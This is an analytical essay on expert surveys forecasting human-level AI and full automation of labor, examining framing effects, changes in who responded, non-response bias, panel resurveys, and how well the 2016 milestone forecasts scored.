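The published figures for 2016 are median answers rather than horizons from averaged curves. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years. People asked for its chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%, though a consistent group would have said 50%. AI Impacts found the same pattern for most tasks and occupations, and in earlier tests on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

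In a separate 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) also estimated that the fixed-probabilities framing made researchers' timelines 57% shorter. Framing was the only significant predictor in the regression that included both demographics and features of the survey.

The gap is already there in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't cause it. The medians below come from AI Impacts for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023.

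| Question | What respondents supplied | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 15, 40, 100 | 5, 20, 50 |
| HLMI | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 1%, 10%, 30% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| FAOL | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 50, 90, 200 | 40, 70, 100 |
| FAOL | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 0.01%, 3% | 0%, 2%, 10% |

(For FAOL in 2016, AI Impacts' page gives 90 years for a 50% chance, while the 2017 paper lists 100.)

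### Why would the format matter?

Grace and colleagues document the effect without explaining it. Anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. The fixed-years form shows people 10, 20 and 50 years for most questions, and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest, and they may take these numbers as a hint about when the event is likely. A form that runs to 50 years could well push forecasts later for something people expect soon, such as automating retail sales. But it should pull forecasts earlier for an event that people otherwise place 70 or 90 years away, and the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for FAOL too.

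AI Impacts meant to ask about 50 years in the HLMI question but printed 40 by mistake in 2016, and kept 40 in later waves for consistency. Zhang and colleagues then asked new respondents about 50 years and people recontacted from 2016 about 40. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether the number of years affects forecasts, but the groups also received different definitions of human-level AI, so any difference between them could come from the definition.

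Respondents could also anchor on their own first answer. The fixed-probabilities form starts with the 10% chance, and someone who has just written "5 years" may not go high enough for the 50% and 90% answers. But this wouldn't explain why the framings already disagree at 10%. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance at 5 years in one group and at 10 years in the other.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities is another possible explanation for the difference. Only the fixed-years group has to write down probabilities, and if its members avoided 95% or 100%, near-term events would look later than they should. The evidence for this is weak, since Adamczewski found that many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. More than a quarter gave 100% when asked whether machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. For a distant event, avoiding numbers near 0% would make the forecast earlier,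 which is again the wrong direction to explain the FAOL results.

The fixed-probabilities form has its own bias. It asks for the year when HLMI reaches a 90% chance, which largely presumes that it will. Someone who doubts this can write "never", but may put down a large number instead. This doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap between the two question forms, because the gap is no wider among sceptics. In 2023, the most sceptical 15% put the 10% chance at 20 years or later in one group and 40 years or later in the other. The median dates for the 50% chance also differ by a factor of two, at 20 and 40 years. The format seems to stretch forecasts across the whole range of opinion, which is hard to explain by something that affects only sceptics or only extreme answers.

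None of this shows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that forecasting research had already documented the difference but gave no clear guidance on which format to prefer, so they averaged the two. The journal paper on the later waves treats the framing effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. It also cites a much larger effect from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, since they work with numbers and know the subject.

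### Every task or every job

The HLMI and FAOL dates were 69 years apart in 2023. In the December 2024 wave they were 56 years apart, based on the dates in Portfolio's report (2042 and 2098). The gap appears in both framings. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a median 10% chance within 20 years and FAOL 0.01%, a thousandfold difference. In 2023 the figures were 30% and 2%.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. One of several explanations they suggest is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Adamczewski's reconstruction allows a rough check of whether this could explain the whole gap. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, the year the FAOL curve reaches 50%. If this assumption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to expect about a 38% chance that some disaster had blocked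 full automation by then. In 2051, the HLMI curve is at a little over 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%, which would imply about a 60% chance of such a disaster within 28 years. Few researchers can believe that, although less extreme expectations of disruption might explain a small part of the gap.

Another suggestion is that the preceding questions about single jobs lower people's expectations. In 2016 the median answers for the hardest job that respondents could think of were 50, 100 and 200 years, almost the same as for FAOL. This match is weak evidence that one answer carries over to the next, because full automation arrives when the last job is automated, so a logical respondent would also give matching answers.

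Asking respondents to think of the hardest job can't explain the whole difference. In the 2023 results, the 50% years for automating the jobs of AI researchers and surgeons are both later than the one for HLMI, and respondents gave dates for those two jobs before they were asked about the hardest one. Their combined forecasts therefore imply that machines will do every task better than people before they can do surgery. Thinking about any concrete job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

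The third possibility is that people read the questions differently. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say their question testing suggests that some respondents may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Respondents may also see a job as more than its tasks, since a nurse, for example, has to notice problems that aren't on any task list. The definition of FAOL blurs this distinction by referring to carrying out an occupation as carrying out "the task".

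Respondents may not pay close attention to definitions. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents when machines would beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much less demanding milestone than HLMI. The 50% year was 2060. When they reanalyzed the 2016 answers about HLMI with the same method, they got 2058. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, unless researchers had become more pessimistic in the meantime.

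All three suggestions remain open because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once. AI Impacts could separate them by adding the assumption about science to FAOL for a random half of respondents, or by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier job questions. It did neither in the 2016, 2022 or 2023 waves. The 13-year shift in HLMI is small beside the unexplained gap between the two questions, which is a good reason not to treat 2047 as the single date AI researchers believe in.

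### Extrapolating from progress so far

AI Impacts also asks about past progress, which can be extrapolated to estimate a date. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest, say how long they have worked there, and estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. The economist Robin Hanson had used this approach before and found that it suggested much longer timelines than asking people directly.

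Hanson's method extrapolates from past progress. If someone has worked on speech recognition for 5 years and thinks the area has covered 20% of the distance, the whole distance takes 25 years at that rate, so 20 remain. In the 2023 results, the median projection was 19 years, a little sooner than the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far sooner than the 93 years for FAOL. Hanson had found that his method gave later dates.

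Grace and colleagues consider the figure an overestimate because the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, while most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up. The formula in their appendix also divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives 25 years in the example above, counted from when the person entered the area. If the team didn't subtract the years already worked, the wait from 2023 would be shorter than 19 years.

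On the other hand, 19 years is a median across areas, and HLMI requires every task, so the slowest areas should matter more than the typical one. Areas also don't correspond neatly to tasks. Speech recognition is defined by its result, but reinforcement learning is a method, and AI could reach human level at everything without reinforcement learning ever reaching it. The paper claims only that it would be surprising if most people expected their own area to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole. By that loose standard, the 19-year figure fits HLMI better than FAOL, though it depends on what people mean by "human level" in their own field.

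### Does a constant wording cancel out?

If the fixed-years framing always adds 17 years, it doesn't affect the change between surveys. The 2022 and 2023 results fit this well, since the horizons for both framings fell by 12 years. Because the surveys were a year apart, each group's date moved about 11 years earlier, close to the 13 years for the pooled date. The 2022 figures come from Grace's first post, written before data cleaning moved the pooled date by a year, so the exact match between the framings is partly luck.

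AI Impacts tested significance only for the fixed-probabilities group, whose trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). The fixed-years group's 12-year drop is weaker evidence because it wasn't tested, but it is hard to see how a format effect could make both groups move together. The framing effect therefore doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, by contrast, shrank by about a third between 2022 and 2023 because the two horizons fell in nearly the same proportion. The choice of question therefore still matters when comparing the two surveys, since both forecasts moved earlier but by different numbers of years.

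Between 2016 and 2022, whether the forecast date moved earlier or later depended on the wording of the question. This may be due to chance, since only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2016 and 202 in 2022. But the argument that the bias from wording cancels out when the wording stays the same holds only if the samples are large enough to make random error small.

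Comparing dates between surveys also assumes that respondents read the words the same way each time. In 2016, "every task" might have suggested robots as much as software. By late 2023, most researchers had used a chatbot, and some may have pictured tasks that could be typed into one. HLMI would then seem closer because they had easier tasks in mind. Familiarity with AI could also push the dates later, if respondents began to imagine the "human workers" in the definition using AI themselves, which would make those workers harder to beat.

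The FAOL answers are some evidence against a large change in how people read "task". In both waves, FAOL respondents had just thought about truck drivers and surgeons, so they were less likely to forget physical work, and their horizon shrank by nearly the same proportion as HLMI's. The fixed-probabilities answers on single tasks are less clear. The wait for a bestselling novel fell by 6.1 years, while the waits for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and driving trucks hardly changed. But the wait for a robot to win a 5-kilometer race also fell by 3.5 years. A real change of opinion about what language models can do would produce much the same pattern, so these answers can't show whether opinions changed or people read "task" differently.

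AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. If earlier questions can push FAOL forecasts decades later, a new order might shift other forecasts too. The 2022 questionnaire included an optional box for comments on how respondents had interpreted the HLMI question. Comparing such comments across surveys would be the most direct way to find out whether researchers still understood the question the same way.

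## Did researchers change their minds, or did different researchers answer?

AI Impacts contacts a new list of authors for each survey, so the year by which respondents give human-level AI a 50% chance can move even if no researcher changes their mind. The 2022 list was a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because the team was sharing the email addresses with another survey. The 2023 list included every author the team could reach from six venues. Most of the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 probably came from changed opinions, but the evidence is indirect because the only team known to have surveyed AI Impacts' respondents again did so in 2019, before the shift.

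### Splitting a shift in two

The aggregate forecast is an average of individual probabilities, so a change in it divides exactly into two parts. Suppose a sample contains two groups, A and B. Group A makes up a share *w* of the sample and on average gives HLMI a chance *a* of existing by some year, while group B gives it a chance *b*. The aggregate for that year is

$$F = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

Between wave 1 and wave 2, the aggregate changes by

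$$F_2 - F_1 = \underbrace{\bar{w}\,(a_2 - a_1) + (1-\bar{w})(b_2 - b_1)}_{\text{changed opinion}} + \underbrace{(w_2 - w_1)(\bar{a} - \bar{b})}_{\text{changed membership}}$$

where a bar means the average of the two waves. Demographers use the same kind of split to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's share of the sample | 50% | 70% |
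| Group A's chance of HLMI by 2050 | 60% | 65% |
| Group B's chance of HLMI by 2050 | 20% | 25% |
| Aggregate chance of HLMI by 2050 | 40% | 53% |

The aggregate forecast rises by 13 points. Five of those points reflect changed opinions, since both groups raised their forecasts by that much. The other eight arise because group A, which expected HLMI sooner all along, grew by 20 percentage points as a share of respondents, and its forecasts were 40 points higher than the other group's (0.2 × 40 = 8).

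The membership part is large only if the mix of respondents changes a lot and the groups disagree a lot. The split works only for groups that somebody has measured, so if newcomers differ from earlier respondents in a way that nobody recorded, that difference is counted in the opinion part.

The 50% year doesn't divide this neatly because it is a point on the curve, not an average. But the combined 50% year always lies between the two groups' 50% years, so changing the mix can't move it by more than the gap between those years.

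### From two venues to six

The biggest known change in who was surveyed was the expansion from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to six venues. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

That comparison slightly understates the difference between the groups, because the subset makes up more than half of the full sample. The paper also compares the original conferences directly with the new ones, and the two groups' 50% years for FAOL differ by about 6.3 years. People from the new venues made up 42% of the sample, so adding them could have moved the FAOL date by only two or three years, while the date moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

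The venue check doesn't account for changes in who publishes at NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers who published there a year apart are probably much alike, but the field had far more time to change between 2016 and 2022. Changes in who was surveyed are therefore a bigger concern for the 19-year shift between 2016 and 2024 than for the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

Respondents were also less likely to finish the questionnaire in 2022, when 536 of 738 (73%) did, than in 2023, when 95% did. A more self-selected group therefore answered the later questions in 2022. Nobody knows whether the people who left had different views on when human-level AI would arrive.

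### Who is more likely to answer

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate.

These gaps matter for the HLMI date only if the missing people expected a different date, and most of the characteristics showed no significant link with the answers. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of either group. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date. This is only weak evidence that the gaps didn't affect the date, because the team compared quarters of the sample with only 36 to 65 people each, and a difference of several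 years could easily go unnoticed in groups that small.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, they expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. They were also less likely to take part, responding at 84% of the base rate according to AI Impacts' FAQ, so the survey underrepresents a group that expects HLMI sooner.

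People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 624 of the 1,609 HLMI respondents whose region the paper lists, or 39%. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, their true share of the field would be about 46%. Their 50% year is 11 years earlier, so raising their share by seven points would bring the published 50% year forward by less than a year.

That estimate is rough, partly because the journal paper's 84% is for people in Asia, not people who studied there. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 39% of respondents had an undergraduate degree from Asia but only 12% worked there.

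Because the gap is only 11 years, where respondents studied can explain only part of the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everyone in the 2023 sample had, the date would have moved by about 11 years. A ten-percentage-point change in the share who studied in Asia would have moved it by about one year.

The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which is harder to account for. These researchers plausibly expect HLMI sooner than academics do, because they see new systems first. If so, underrepresenting them makes the aggregate date later, and researchers' opinions moved by more than the five years between 2047 and 2042.

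The effect is probably modest because these people were never a large part of the sample. If their share fell from 6% to 2%, and they gave HLMI by 2047 a chance 30 percentage points higher than everyone else did, the aggregate chance would fall by only 1.2 points. A bigger problem is that we can't tell from respondents' answers what the missing people think. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics' and other researchers' forecast dates, but most industry researchers don't work at frontier labs, and those labs have changed a lot since then.

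### The people who ignored the invitation

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not respond to the survey. Critics argue that those who did respond may be unusually worried about AI, which would inflate the survey's estimates of extinction risk. Similarly, the forecast dates could be too early, because researchers who think human-level AI is close have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it.

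Katja Grace defends the response rate in the AI Impacts FAQ. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but around 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger than the 2023 wave, got 4%. These comparisons show that the rate isn't unusually low, but they don't rule out bias. Depending on why people decline, a survey with a 40% response rate can be more biased than one with a 10% rate.

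Grace also argues that most people can't decide whether to take part based on AI risk before they open the survey, because the invitation doesn't mention it. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2022, she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates before reminders were similar across the versions, at 8–9%. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

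Grace also tried to find out whether people declined the survey because of their opinions. In 2024, non-respondents could follow a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, and two of them gave objections to the consequences of such research among their reasons. Grace acknowledges that twelve answers from tens of thousands of emails can't settle much.

Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so the figure can't be the result of people worried about AI being more likely to take the survey.

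Grace's FAQ reports this check only for the risk questions, but the journal paper has enough data for a rough version on dates. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If all of them had been certain it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the aggregate chance by that year from 50% to (50 − 7.6) / 92.4, or about 46%. The curve is fairly flat there, so that drop could move the 50% date later by several years. But this is an extreme case, because many people who have thought hard about the subject must doubt that HLMI is near.

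A constant bias would also affect both waves alike and largely cancel out of the comparison. For bias to explain the drop between 2022 and 2023, people who expect HLMI soon would have to have become much more likely to respond. That could have happened after ChatGPT's release, but the overall response rate fell slightly, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023.

Grace lists non-response among the survey's real limitations and suggests measuring its effect by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently.

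### Asking the same people again

The direct way to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered is a panel, which surveys the same people again. Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019, alongside a fresh sample, and believed it was the first for forecasts of AI progress.

For the fresh sample, the survey team contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They got 524 responses (20%) and used the HLMI forecasts of 289 people. For the panel, they wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their own 2016 answers.

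The two groups answered different questions. The 49 panel members got the 2016 definition of HLMI word for word, each with the same framing as before. The new sample got an easier target, machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of tasks, with no requirement to be cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers differently from AI Impacts, drawing a single curve from the median shape and median scale of everyone's gamma curves. They reanalyzed the 2016 answers in the same way, so the 2016 and 2019 dates below are comparable with each other but not with the dates AI Impacts published.

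| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2016 sample | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 | 42 years |
| Fresh sample, 2019 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 | 41 years |
| Panel, answers from 2016 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 | 46 years |
| Panel, answers from 2019 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 | 57 years |

The separate samples' forecasts barely differ, but the returning group moved its date 14 years later and lowered its probability of HLMI by 2050 from 31% to 18%. At face value, people who had answered in 2016 became more doubtful and newer researchers offset the change, so the averages looked stable. The opinion and membership parts of the formula nearly cancelled out.

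There are good reasons not to believe this. The panel's shift was not statistically significant, with p-values of about .10 and .11 on the two main tests. It also depends on which form people received:

| Returning respondents | Median answers in 2016 | Median answers in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people): years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17, 47, 97 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people): chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 2%, 10%, 22% | 1%, 4%, 10% |

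The 27 people in the first group hardly changed their views. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2063 in 2016 to 2059 in 2019, as the wait fell from 47 years to 40. In the second group, of 22 people, the median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues got p = .86 for the first group and p = .03 for the second, but correcting for two tests roughly doubles the second figure, to just above the usual cutoff of .05. So the 14-year shift comes largely from 22 people, and it may be noise.

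The panel wasn't typical of the 2016 sample either. Only 14% of the people who replied to the second survey had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. That would tend to make the returning group's dates later, and in 2016 its 50% year was already four years later than the whole sample's. (In a regression with all the demographic variables together, none of them significantly predicted who came back.)

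The easier definition also complicates the comparison. If it made the fresh sample's forecast earlier, the 2060 date could mask a move towards later dates like the panel's. The 16-year gap between the two groups in 2019 combines the effects of the definition and of who answered, and the study can't separate them.

The panel also forecast some of the milestones, and 41 people gave usable answers. Their forecasts did not change significantly overall, though the fixed-probabilities answers moved later (p = .04). But Zhang and colleagues had changed the question from when a lab could do the task to when someone would do it and make the result public, which alone would make the dates later.

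The 2019 panel therefore doesn't show that the returning researchers changed their minds, and it doesn't cover 2022 to 2024. But it shows that the method works. AI Impacts could write again to the 1,714 people who gave HLMI forecasts in 2023. If they gave usable answers at the same rate as the 2016 group, about 14%, that would produce around 240 matched pairs, nearly five times as many as in 2019.

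### A panel that began in 2025

A different organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, now asks the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and a separate group from the general public.

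In that round, the institute repeated a question from the first one, in the summer of 2025. The institute asked panelists how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

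These averages cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both rounds, so the membership part of the formula is zero and the whole change comes from people changing their minds. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. Two fresh samples could have produced the same small rise in the average, but they would not have shown these individual changes.

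Panels also have problems, because some people drop out and the 264 who stayed may differ from those who left. Answering regular questions about AI may also make panelists follow the news more closely than other experts do.

The panel's results don't yet show whether its members have changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports dates from the eighth round only. Panelists estimated the chance that "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90%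 of the useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore not a 50% year in the sense that AI Impacts uses. Someone who held both median views would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that panelists agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The chance would reach 50% when the conditional curve reached 62.5%, around 2057 if the curve rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The panelists' agreement could also come some time after the first system that qualifies.

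The difference between 2050 and the 2042 that Portfolio reports doesn't show that experts became less bullish between December 2024 and spring 2026. The LEAP question leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, both of which should make its target easier to reach than HLMI. LEAP's respondents also include economists and policy researchers, whom AI Impacts invites only if they have published at one of its six venues.

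## Which milestones arrived earlier than the respondents expected?

Milestones in language, coding and mathematics have mostly arrived before the year by which respondents gave them a 50% chance. Several milestones in game playing and robotics had not arrived when that year passed. The biggest surprise is in mathematics, where respondents in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem by 2050, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026.

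### What counts as early?

If the forecasts are good, about half of all milestones should arrive by their 50% year, so an arrival before then is not a mistake. An arrival before the 10% year is a miss, because a good forecaster expects it only one time in ten. An arrival after the 90% year is equally unlikely and is also a miss.

The 2016 questionnaire had 32 milestones. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three milestones should eventually arrive before the year by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. If the outcomes were also independent, seven or more would do so about 4% of the time.

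But the outcomes aren't independent. One advance, such as a much better language model, can make essay writing, question answering and coding feasible in the same year. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the expected number of early misses would still be about three, but the standard deviation would rise from 1.7 to 4.6, so eight early misses would not be unusual. Several early arrivals in one area are therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the same number spread across unrelated tasks.

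A demonstration also has to match the milestone's exact wording. A program that beats StarCraft professionals through a direct data feed doesn't meet a milestone that requires it to play from a video of the screen. Even when a demonstration matches exactly, the task may have become feasible earlier.

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey lists a 50% year for nearly every task, pooled from both question framings. The 10% years used here are median answers from only the half of respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing. Each task drew between 24 and 52 answers in total, so each 10% year rests on roughly 12 to 26 people. The fixed-probabilities framing also tends to give earlier dates, which makes an arrival before one of these 10% years more surprising.

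### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the 2016 milestone forecasts in February 2023 by looking for public evidence that an AI system had done each task. Because the definition gives a lab a year to build such a system, he compared the results with what respondents had expected by about the start of 2022, five and a half years after the survey.

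He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the median forecasts that respondents had expected about 9.

| Chance respondents gave by early 2022 | Milestones | Met, in Levermore's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Six milestones therefore arrived before their 50% years: writing simple Python code, transcribing noisy speech, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, explaining a game-playing program's moves, and answering two kinds of difficult factual question. Four had not arrived although their 50% years had passed: folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The other four he counted as met were winning at poker, sorting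 very long lists, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, and answering simple factual questions from the web.

The pattern fits his summary that AI had moved faster than respondents expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The totals of 10 and 9 are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled, so they make the forecasts look a little more accurate than they were.

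Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For *N* forecasts, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times as soon, 0.29. So up to early 2023, there was no sign that respondents were too slow or too fast across the board.

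A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, however. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored almost exactly the same, although a forecaster would have needed to know in advance that about 31% of them would arrive. The respondents were only moderately better than chance at telling which tasks would come first. When Levermore reassigned their forecasts to the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, but that was a single draw. The average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

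He worried that his method was unfair to the respondents because it rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task 10% within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10%. Drawing a straight line between the stated points instead gives a score of about 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers because the fixed-years answers were not yet due. For those, AI Impacts asked the other half of the 2016 sample how likely each task was to be feasible within 10 years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. The two halves often disagreed. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, respondents asked for dates gave a median of 10 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities put the chance within 10 years at 27.5%. Comparing all 32 ten-year answers with what has happened would give the first real evidence on which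 framing is more accurate. It would also be a much larger test than Levermore's, because 28 of the 32 median 50% years have now passed, compared with 8 when he did his scoring.

### Who decides whether a task is done?

Levermore calls his judgments somewhat subjective, and a few of them affect the score a lot. He reversed two after readers objected. He had first counted the StarCraft milestone as met because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional players, but he changed it to unmet because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players under fair conditions and didn't play from a video of the screen. He changed the milestone about explaining game moves from unmet to met after ChatGPT clearly explained its moves in a game of Scrabble.

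The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the milestone is met. The other change alone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Respondents had given that task a low probability, so counting it as met added a large penalty.

In the Python milestone, the system "is given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex is a language model trained on public code, which certainly included sorting programs, so it was unclear whether it qualified. Levermore decided that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone asks it to do the task, not to its training data. This seems right, because other milestones specify what the training data may contain and this one doesn't.

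He counted the history essay milestone as unmet, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Within weeks, a reader pointed him to better essays from the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He agreed that they met the standard but did not change his verdict, because Bing's chatbot came out after his deadline. Counting the essay as met would have raised the score from 0.21 to 0.24, which is close to what someone would get by answering 50% to everything.

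The Angry Birds milestone shows how much the definition of feasibility matters. Respondents thought it one of the easiest tasks, and 2022 was the median year by which they gave it a 90% chance of being feasible. Nobody had done it by early 2023, but probably no leading lab had seriously tried, since beating people at a 2009 phone game would bring it little credit. Levermore guessed, without putting much weight on it, that if top labs had spent the previous year on the neglected tasks, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of these four: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry, and beating the best Go players after no more practice than a human gets. If he is right, some of the late milestones may have been late only because labs had not worked on them.

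### Forecasts for tasks that AI had already done

In the 2022 survey, respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT achieved a few months later and at least one that AI had arguably already met. Critics have argued that respondents who don't know what AI can do today can't be trusted to forecast what it will do in 2047, and that the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may have been luck.

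Part of this comes from the aggregation, since respondents can't name a date before the survey. Suppose some respondents know that a task is done, while the rest put its 50% point ten years away and give it the same chance each year until it happens. If the combined forecast is five years, about 29% of respondents know. So some respondents may have known that a task was finished even when the combined forecast was five years, but most either didn't know or disagreed that it was done.

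The 2023 results give the critics more support. Grace and colleagues rank the tasks by when respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do them, and simple Python code and the history essay rightly come first and second. But respondents expected machines to fold laundry and write a bestselling novel before they could explain their own game moves, although Levermore had counted the explanations as done eight months earlier. He had also counted sorting long lists as done, and respondents placed it just before laundry.

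The respondents may have been right on some of these. The milestone requires explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman" for any computer game that a machine can play well, and a good account of one Scrabble game falls far short of that. The survey assigned tasks at random, so someone who works on image recognition might have had to forecast a result in speech or robotics without knowing the state of the art there.

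Respondents did react to ChatGPT where it was most relevant. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait until AI could give good answers to questions without a settled answer fell by 5.0 years in the fixed-probabilities group, and the expected wait for transcribing speech fell by 2.7 years. Both drops were larger than chance would easily explain. The answers seem to reflect slow and patchy knowledge of individual results more than ignorance of AI in general.

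### The mathematics milestones

The surveys include three hard mathematics milestones, and respondents in every wave expected at least one of them to take decades.

The Putnam milestone requires a system to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam math competition. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2050. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected it within ten years.

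A second milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself. The 50% year was 2059 in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues' preprint on the 2023 survey puts it 22 years away, in 2045. ChatGPT's release hardly affected this forecast, as the trimmed mean in the fixed-probabilities group changed by less than a tenth of a year between 2022 and 2023.

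The hardest milestone was first included in the 2023 survey. It requires a system to solve one problem from a list of "long-standing unsolved problems", such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050.

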